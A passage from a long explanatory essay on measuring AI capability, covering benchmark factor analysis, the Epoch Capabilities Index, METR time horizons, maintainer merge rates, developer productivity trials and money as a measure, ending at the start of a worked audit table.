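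| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 34 tasks | 3 | 33% of shared variation |
| Kearns | Open models, 19 tasks | 5 | 72% of shared variation |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding which factors to keep. One common rule is to keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than a single benchmark contains. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first factor accounted for 4.5 benchmarks' worth of variation out of five, leaving only half a benchmark's worth, so no second factor could have passed. Yet the next pattern in the data made some sense, because it separated GSM8K and HumanEval (school mathematics and short coding problems) from the harder MATH and GPQA.

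Another rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor if it is larger than the factors that appear in random data. Those random factors are smaller when the data cover more models, so a small real factor is more likely to be kept in a study of many models.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its factor analysis of five benchmarks left out MMLU-Pro, and including it could have weakened the general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers 421 model configurations, points out that the number of factors beyond the general one depends as much on the rule used to choose it as on the data. It therefore also tests whether the factors improve predictions.

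Nearly all these studies find a large general factor, and they differ mainly over how small a pattern can be and still count as a separate factor. The general factor is good evidence for the link from programming to other abilities, at least among models that vary widely.

### What the general factor tracks

A general factor can reflect something other than an ability. In a group of children aged 2 to 16, height, vocabulary and shoe size all rise together. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, which would mostly reflect age. The factor would be useful for guessing a child's vocabulary from their shoe size across the whole group, but not within a class of ten-year-olds, because they are all about the same age.

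For language models, size may play the part of age, since larger models tend to do better on most tasks. Kearns found that size, measured by the number of weights, accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation may come from things like better training data and methods.

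Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities" model that treats an AI model's size as one cause of its capabilities, and connects capabilities to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This gives three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, instead of one factor with 72%. Size still accounts for 38% to 55% of the variation in each factor.

Kearns presents the method as a way to remove a dominant factor that is a proxy for size. But a version that uses the S-curve and leaves out size gives almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve must be the main reason the dominant factor broke up. The number of abilities an analyst finds depends partly on how they assume scores change with ability.

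The new method also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.56, so scores on other tasks provide a lot of information that size does not.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks last only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right, so few can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-known single number for general ability, addresses this problem.

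The ECI uses item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. In education, each question has its own difficulty. Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as a single item and assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

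To get from a score s back to capability, one rearranges the formula:

C − D = (1/α) ln(s/(1 − s))

The fraction s/(1 − s) is the odds of success. With α = 1, a model that scores 88% has odds of 0.88/0.12, or 7.3. The logarithm of 7.3 is 2.0, so the model's ability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 27% has odds of 0.37, with a logarithm of −1.0, so its ability is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and 3 units below the first model's.

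The same arithmetic can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 88% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, the third model is 3 units above the old model and 3 units below the new one, so the new model is 6 units above the old one. In its original analysis, Epoch AI estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from around 200 models and 40 benchmarks.

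Benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius assigned numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with an ECI of 130.

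Reducing a model's benchmark results to one number also loses information. A model can do as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an ECI of 160, but have an ECI of 155 because it does worse on other benchmarks. An index with more mathematics would rank that model higher. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

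### Elo-type ratings

Chess players use a similar formula. If two players have Elo ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

In the Elo system, a 100-point lead gives a player an expected score of 64%, whoever the players are, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1. With α = 1 and a benchmark as the opponent, the ECI formula is the Elo formula in different units. One ECI unit before rescaling equals about 174 Elo points.

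Elo ratings can reasonably be considered an interval scale, because equal differences in rating multiply the odds of winning by the same amount. They work well for chess because being good at chess is almost the same as winning games. AI leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena use similar ratings, based on people choosing the better of two replies. These ratings measure how often people prefer a model's replies, and voters may prefer a reply because it sounds confident or is long. Kearns notes that researchers have also shown that developers distorted the Arena's rankings by reporting results selectively.

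The ECI loses part of this advantage by giving each benchmark its own slope α, so a one-unit gap between two models no longer means the same increase in the odds of success on every benchmark. The better model's odds are 2.7 times the other's on a benchmark with α = 1, and 7.4 times on one with α = 2.

### Why errors grow near saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to 100% that their scores no longer distinguish them. A benchmark works only within a certain range, like a kitchen thermometer that stops at 100 °C.

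This is because, under the formula, a small rise in capability raises the score by αs(1 − s) times as much. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the curve is about five times flatter at 95%. An error of one percentage point in the score there produces an error in estimated capability about five times as large as it would at 50%.

Estimates made with Epoch AI's public code agree with this calculation. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would put a model's ECI at 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% would put it at 176 ± 4. These figures imply that scores scatter by almost 4 percentage points around the curve.

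The estimates assume that the scatter is the same at every score, but it is usually smaller near the top. If the scatter came only from the limited number of questions, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7 instead of 4. But errors in the answer key do more harm near the top. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and the formula cannot distinguish it from a much weaker model.

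The same figures show how little one benchmark reveals about general ability. Suppose the 500 coding tasks had the slope and scatter of that FrontierMath tier. Scores of 70% and 64% would then put models A and B 1.3 ECI points apart, with a standard error of about 1.2 if the two errors are independent. The 6-point lead was strong evidence that A was better at tasks of that kind, because both models took the same tasks, but the implied lead in general ability is only slightly more than one standard error.

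### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in hours of human work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the model itself works.

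METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human working time for a task, usually averaged over the successful attempts, stands in for how difficult the task is for an AI model. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. If h is 4 hours and β is 1 (with natural logarithms), the chance is 80% for one-hour tasks and 20% for 16-hour tasks.

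This is the ECI formula again, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But METR gets the difficulty from how long people take to do a task, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. METR's method partly answers Voudouris and colleagues, who criticise item response theory because researchers usually infer difficulty from performance instead of measuring a task's demands independently.

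However, the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

The human times are also uncertain. In a review of its methods, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR's staff estimate the time, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest times in the set are probably too long on average, because an extreme value in noisy data is often extreme partly by chance. METR roughly estimated that correcting for this would reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0%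 to 60%.

Better results can also lower the fitted horizon. METR took the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The horizon fell to 9 hours. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) also warns that the 80% horizon is not independent of the 50% horizon, because one slope has to describe both ends of the curve.

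By early 2026 the best models were close to saturating METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. When METR left out the few public tasks, its estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the estimate fell because a handful of tasks can change it substantially. METR later labelled all measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

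### The November 2026 results

METR then added tasks that take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. In METR's earlier results, time horizons doubled about every four months.

Some AI capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on coding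 tasks is therefore much weaker evidence of how well a model chooses what to work on than of how well it codes.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the human times were treated. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but this shared error cancels out of the growth rate.

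An error that grows with task length would not cancel. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks will look shorter than they should, and true growth will be faster than measured growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

On a graph, the ECI rises in a nearly straight line, while time horizons curve steeply upwards. People see steady progress in the first graph and explosive growth in the second. Critics of both measures argue that the graphs show the same thing on different vertical scales, and that neither ECI nor time horizon is an interval scale of ability.

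The argument starts with the assumed curve. Suppose someone prefers to measure capability as K = eᶜ and difficulty as B = eᴰ. The ECI formula becomes

score = K^α/(K^α + B^α)

This predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But models at 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the second, so steps that are equal on the first scale are unequal on the second. No set of benchmark scores could show which scale is right. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then correspond to a 16-fold increase in the time horizon.

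Even if everyone agreed to use C, the sizes of the gaps would depend on the shape of the curve. With the usual logistic curve, the step from 99% to 99.9% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 88%. With the bell-shaped normal distribution, which fits many tests about equally well, the first step is about two-thirds as large as the second. The choice of curve matters less in the middle of the range.

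The raw results also support this. Each time the time horizon doubles, the share of METR's tasks solved rises by about 6 percentage points. This is roughly what one would expect from the earlier task set, whose tasks ranged from about 1 second to 30 hours. That range covers nearly 17 doublings, so if the tasks were spread evenly across them, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks. If the share of tasks solved rises at a steady rate, the time horizon therefore grows exponentially.

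Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured ability directly, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which seems absurd. The gain is only 1.3 doublings, whereas going from 1 minute to 293 minutes takes 8.2.

The example is a good argument against treating hours as units of ability, but it does not show that the hours are meaningless. Working time is on a ratio scale, so a 12-hour task is more than twice as long as a 5-hour one. The claim that models can now do tasks twice as long is about human work, and it can be true whatever one thinks about ability. But it depends on whose working time one uses. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from METR's code, and few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times as able.

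The logarithm of time is uneven even as a scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed data from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose by almost the same amount with each doubling. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

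Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. The formula isn't enough to justify the claim that equal gains are equally impressive. Thermometer makers had a similar problem, because which temperature differences counted as equal depended on the fluid they chose. Thomson solved it by basing a temperature scale on Carnot's theory of heat engines, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI ability.

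### The apparent acceleration in 2024

The dispute matters most for claims that progress has sped up. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, and had too little data on the fourth, WeirdML, to rule one out. The three that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up.

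Critics suggest that part of the acceleration could come from the measurements. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models that exist at the time. Around 2024 they produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the same skills that new models were trained on. An index that includes more of these tests will rise faster even if progress elsewhere doesn't speed up. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. Epoch AI's method estimates each benchmark's slope, so it can correct for this, but only if all benchmarks have curves of the same basic shape.

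METR's earlier set of tasks similarly combines two groups, 66 very short tasks and 162 mostly longer ones. Suppose a long task has 100 steps and a model must get each one right. If its success rate per step improves from 99% to 99.5%, its chance of completing the whole task rises from 37% to 61%. On a single-step task, the same improvement adds only half a percentage point. Steady progress would therefore seem to speed up once models could reliably do the short tasks and began to succeed at the long ones. Fitting one slope to both types of task would also explain why correcting Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks lowered its horizon.

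Fithian's flat stretch offers another partial explanation. The best models reached a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so they had recently passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where the horizon can grow quickly with little gain in ability. The flat stretch cannot explain the growth since then. The horizon rose from 1 hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in 11 months, doubling about every 3 months. Even the lower end of that model's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, implies a doubling about every 4.6 months. The recent growth rate in task length is therefore better supported than the claim that ability began to improve faster in 2024.

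### Order, agreement and the set of models

Even if every link in a chain of proxies has a positive correlation, the two ends of the chain can be unrelated. This weakens the case for ranking models by score, which even critics who reject the gaps between scores usually accept. They argue that a model with a higher score is probably better as long as each link has a positive correlation. If the general factor accounts for 70% of the variation in a benchmark, the benchmark's correlation with the factor is about 0.84. The benchmark is then guaranteed to correlate positively with general ability only if the factor's correlation with general ability is more than about 0.55. This is plausible, but nobody can check it without an independent measure of general ability.

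Epoch AI infers difficulty from models' scores and METR infers it from how long tasks take humans, yet models that do well on one scale usually do well on the other. This agreement is some evidence for the order in which the scales rank models. But both scales rely heavily on coding and other tasks with checkable answers, and developers train their models on such tasks. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement between Perrin's and Millikan's methods was for Avogadro's number.

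The estimates also depend on what else is in the analysis. Epoch AI fits all models together, so a model's ECI can change when Epoch AI adds other models or benchmarks, even if nobody retests that model. METR fits each model separately, so its estimates change when it adds tasks but not when it adds other models. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks by 34% in January 2026 but re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

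Kearns raises a deeper problem: these statistical methods assume that the models are a fair sample from a stable population, but developers tend to release only the models that did well in their own tests, and each generation differs from the last. A general factor found among the models of 2024 may not describe those of 2027.

### Which claims each number supports

| Number | Order | Size of the gap | Rate of progress |
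|---|---|---|---|
| Elo-type rating | Which model wins more often | Odds of winning | Change in the odds, if the judges and contests stay similar |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Which model does better across benchmarks, if the gap exceeds the error | Only if one accepts the assumed curve | Only if one also accepts that the benchmarks stay comparable |
| METR's time horizon | Which model does better on software tasks, if the gap exceeds the error | Hours of human work, often uncertain by a factor of 2 or more | Doubling time, which is fairly robust for the past |

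The doubling time is less useful for forecasting. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. The curves fit equally well and are similar for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

In November 2026, a claim about AI research depended on a version of the ECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). The supporting graph uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Epoch AI*, a short online profile of the organisation, explains that this version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its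 values are not comparable with the public ones.

Saying that the rate of progress has doubled assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in ability, but it does not depend on where the scale's zero is or how big its units are. If a company's models go from 100 to 110 in one year and to 130 in the next, the rate has doubled on that scale. However, someone could stretch the lower part of the scale until the two steps were the same size, without changing the order of any models.

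The same data points can also fit different trends. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR argues in its report against a jump alone, but the graph does not clearly distinguish a doubled rate from a jump with a smaller speed-up. Outsiders have little other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

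## From measured ability to performance in real work

Even if every link so far holds and model A has more general ability than model B, a company may still get less useful work from A, because jobs differ from tests in ways that change how much a given ability helps.

### What changes between a test and a job

Benchmark tasks usually specify what counts as success. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a faster replacement for part of a software library. The instructions list which features to leave out, describe how to treat unusual inputs, and require the replacement to be at least 5,000 times as fast on one type of problem.

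People at work rarely give such complete instructions. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, describes what engineers expect without asking for it. If someone reports a bug in one part of a program, for example, a good engineer will look for the same bug in similar parts, reuse existing code where possible, and write tests that would catch the bug if it came back.

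Automatic tests check little of this. They can show that code gives the right results on particular inputs, but not that the next programmer will understand it. So a person usually has to review the code, which takes time. Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes to fix a typical bug by hand and r minutes to review a model's fix, and always spots a bad fix and starts again. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average time per bug is

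r + 60(1 − p)

Model A has a success rate of 70% and model B 64%, however long a review takes. If a review takes 15 minutes, the average time falls to 33 minutes with A and about 37 with B. If it takes 40 minutes, the averages are 58 minutes with A and 61.6 with B, so the engineer would do better without B. At 45 minutes, neither model saves any time.

Reviewers also miss things, and the harm from a missed mistake varies enormously. Suppose a model makes 5 mistakes in every 100 changes, nobody notices them in time, and each correct change is worth $100 to the company. If the model works on the canteen's menu page, where a mistake costs $20 to put right, 100 changes are worth

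95 × $100 − 5 × $20 = $9,400

If it works on the payroll system, where a mistake costs $20,000, the company loses $90,500. At a 5% error rate, the company breaks even when a mistake costs 19 times what a correct change is worth.

Weighting errors by cost can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose A makes 3 mistakes, one of them in payroll, and B makes 8, all on the menu page. A benchmark that counts every item equally ranks A higher, but A's mistakes cost $20,040 and B's cost $160.

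### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge into its official version. METR (2026) used maintainers' decisions to check how well SWE-bench Verified scores indicate usefulness. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

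The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of these fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. Maintainers' decisions are evidently a noisy standard, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below benchmark scores (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of their changes, or 33% after the adjustment.

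The 68% is uncertain by about 7 points because it rests on only 47 fixes, and METR did not include this uncertainty. If the true figure were 54%, the gap would still be about 16 points. The study is therefore strong evidence that the test scores were too high for these models, but weaker evidence of the size of the error.

METR also found that merge rates improved more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show that the gap between test scores and merge rates is widening.

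FrontierCode tries to build the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some of their criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet for a maintainer to accept the change. A solution that fails a blocker scores 0, and any other solution gets a weighted score for correctness, design and thoroughness.

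| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of solutions that clear every blocker separately from the score. That share can't be lower than the score, because a solution that clears the blockers earns at most full marks. A score of 45.5% therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's work.

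Version 2.0, from October 2026, separates models that looked similar on version 1.1. Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models Cognition lists. But Cognition made the standards stricter and the tasks larger at the same time, so the scores don't show which change caused SWE-2's drop.

FrontierCode may also be stricter than real projects. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found subtle faults in the merged code. A model could fail a task with code that the project would have accepted.

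### Freelance and professional work

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI released in February 2025, contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid $1 million in total. A model earns a job's fee if its code passes tests written by engineers or, in jobs that involve choosing between proposals, if it makes the same choice as the original manager. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000. Weighting by fee gives larger jobs more influence on the score, but the fee reflects the cost of human labour rather than the harm a mistake would do.

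GDPval, from September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's document, spreadsheet or design with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. This method comes closer to a real standard than an automatic test, but the instructions are complete and there are no questions or corrections while the model works. METR suspects that people who infer usefulness directly from a GDPval-type score will overestimate it, as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

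### Trials of developers' speed

Instead of relying on benchmark scores, researchers can measure directly whether people work faster with AI. METR (2026) has done this twice. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), though Dubach notes that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster. The leading models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

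The result does not apply to all programmers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes an earlier trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average. The gain was mostly among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, and METR's participants were in this group.

METR's second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

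METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

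A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected to finish much faster with AI. If developers can tell in advance where AI will help, the tasks they held back would have raised the average speed-up by an unknown amount.

When individuals work faster, their company does not always speed up. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. Dubach puts the gain for whole organisations at roughly 10%, based on six research efforts. The Faros figures come from a vendor and do not show that AI caused the extra bugs, but they are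 consistent with the arithmetic of review time.

### What agents complete inside OpenAI

The most recent evidence from real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

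Success depended heavily on the kind of task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. The average success rate can therefore rise when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents stay the same. If a team did only these two kinds of task and the share of monitoring grew from 20% to 50%, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52%.

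OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the doubling since March may reflect better choices of task as well as better agents. This matters a lot if the figures are used to measure ability, though it hardly matters for measuring how much work agents now do.

In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers also described things the success rates don't measure. They criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop". When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

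### Overstated ability or unused ability

When a model scores well on a benchmark but disappoints in real work, the score may have overstated its ability, or its users may not be making full use of the ability it has. A buyer should discount the score in the first case, while in the second, better instructions, tools or working habits could improve the results.

METR's merge study found signs of both. Some of the changes that passed the tests did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had overstated the models' ability. Others broke the project's style conventions, which the models might have followed if told to. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after the maintainer comments on it. METR therefore says that the study does not show a limit on what the models can do.

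To separate the two explanations, evaluators have to hold the model fixed and change how people use it. If maintainers accept the model's work after evaluators give it the project's style guide and a round of comments, the model already had the ability. If maintainers still reject the work after a serious effort of this kind, the score probably overstated the ability. New test items also help, because a model that memorised the old ones will do worse on the new ones, however well people use it.

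METR's two developer trials can't separate the effect of newer models from that of more practice, because the ten returning developers had both. A pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer, because it randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. All of them had the same task, making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

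Because assignment was random, the difference should be due to the model rather than the users' experience. Nobody had to work without AI, so the design avoids the refusals that spoiled the second trial. However, it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The task also has a single clear measure of success, so it resembles a benchmark item more than most research does.

### When benchmarks understate practical change

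Models can also become more useful without a large rise in their scores. In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 6 points, partly because of faulty tests. Yet the programmer Simon Willison felt that models released in November 2025 had made a whole class of harder coding problems practical. He describes small improvements that together tip "across an invisible capability line" (Willison, 2026).

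Review time could create such a line. If reviewing a model's fix takes 40 minutes and fixing the bug by hand takes 60, the model saves time only when it succeeds on more than two-thirds of bugs. A gain of a few percentage points near that line can lead many people to start using a tool they had rejected. Willison's account is one person's impression, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be, but some changes in companies' practices are easier to count. *Vibe Coding* reports that agents at the payments company Stripe now produce more than 1,300 merged changes a week that contain no human-written code.

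Benchmarks also understate usefulness when they count only unaided success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports on OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully. A test that allows no help would count those tasks as failures, even though a researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent could save an afternoon of work.

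### Money as a measure

Since jobs, errors and reviewers vary so much, we could ask what a model is worth in money instead of scoring it. A sensible buyer already considers the cost of mistakes and the time spent on review when deciding how much to pay. Monetary values also let us compare different kinds of work, such as coding and translation. They have no ceiling at 100%, and they are on a ratio scale, so $200 is twice $100.

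But twice the money does not mean twice the ability. A payment depends on what the buyer believes the model is worth, which may differ from its actual worth. The actual worth depends on the job and on how well people use the model, as well as on the model's ability.

People's beliefs about how much AI helps them are a weak proxy for its effect on their work. The developers in METR's first trial thought that AI had made them 20% faster, so they would presumably have paid for tools that were slowing them down. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep its best agents for three months, but the question was hypothetical.

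Real sacrifices are better evidence, such as when some developers turned down METR's $50 an hour because they did not want to work without AI. Their refusals may still partly measure how comfortable AI makes the work rather than how much it adds to output. One developer who took part in the trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Willingness to pay also depends on what else is for sale. Suppose a bug fix by model A saves a company $100, and a fix by model B saves $95 and costs $10. The company should pay no more than $15 for A's fix, because at any higher price it would do better with B. If B's maker goes out of business, that limit rises to $100, even though A's fix is no better than before.

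Spending on agents can also rise without the agents becoming more useful per dollar. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day, and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds rapid growth in such use. These amounts are based on OpenAI's list prices for customers. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that the October increase could reflect more activity, a switch to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and their harnesses behave.

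Money is probably the best measure for a company deciding whether to buy A, if the company measures actual savings in its own work and includes the cost of mistakes. Money is a weaker measure for a regulator, because what a buyer pays leaves out harm to other people. It is weaker still for judging a model's ability, since prices and habits can change while the model stays the same.

Measuring output instead of payments raises the problem of what to count. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but it had added so much computing power that eWeek could not tell how much of the increase came from agents. The main output of AI research is better models, which researchers assess with benchmarks. METR used benchmark results to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building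 AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anyone who cites that speed-up as proof that high-scoring models are useful in real work is using benchmark scores to measure both the models' ability and the output of that work.

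## Auditing a whole chain, with numbers

The developer of models A and B has published their total scores on 500 coding tasks. A solved 350 (70%) and B solved 320 (64%). The developer concludes that A is more capable and will do more useful work for customers. To test this, an auditor has to put a number on every link in the chain, and most of those numbers will be guesses.

| Input | Value | Status |
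|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 350 and 320 of 500 | Published |
| Tasks on which each model has an even chance | 100 | Assumed |
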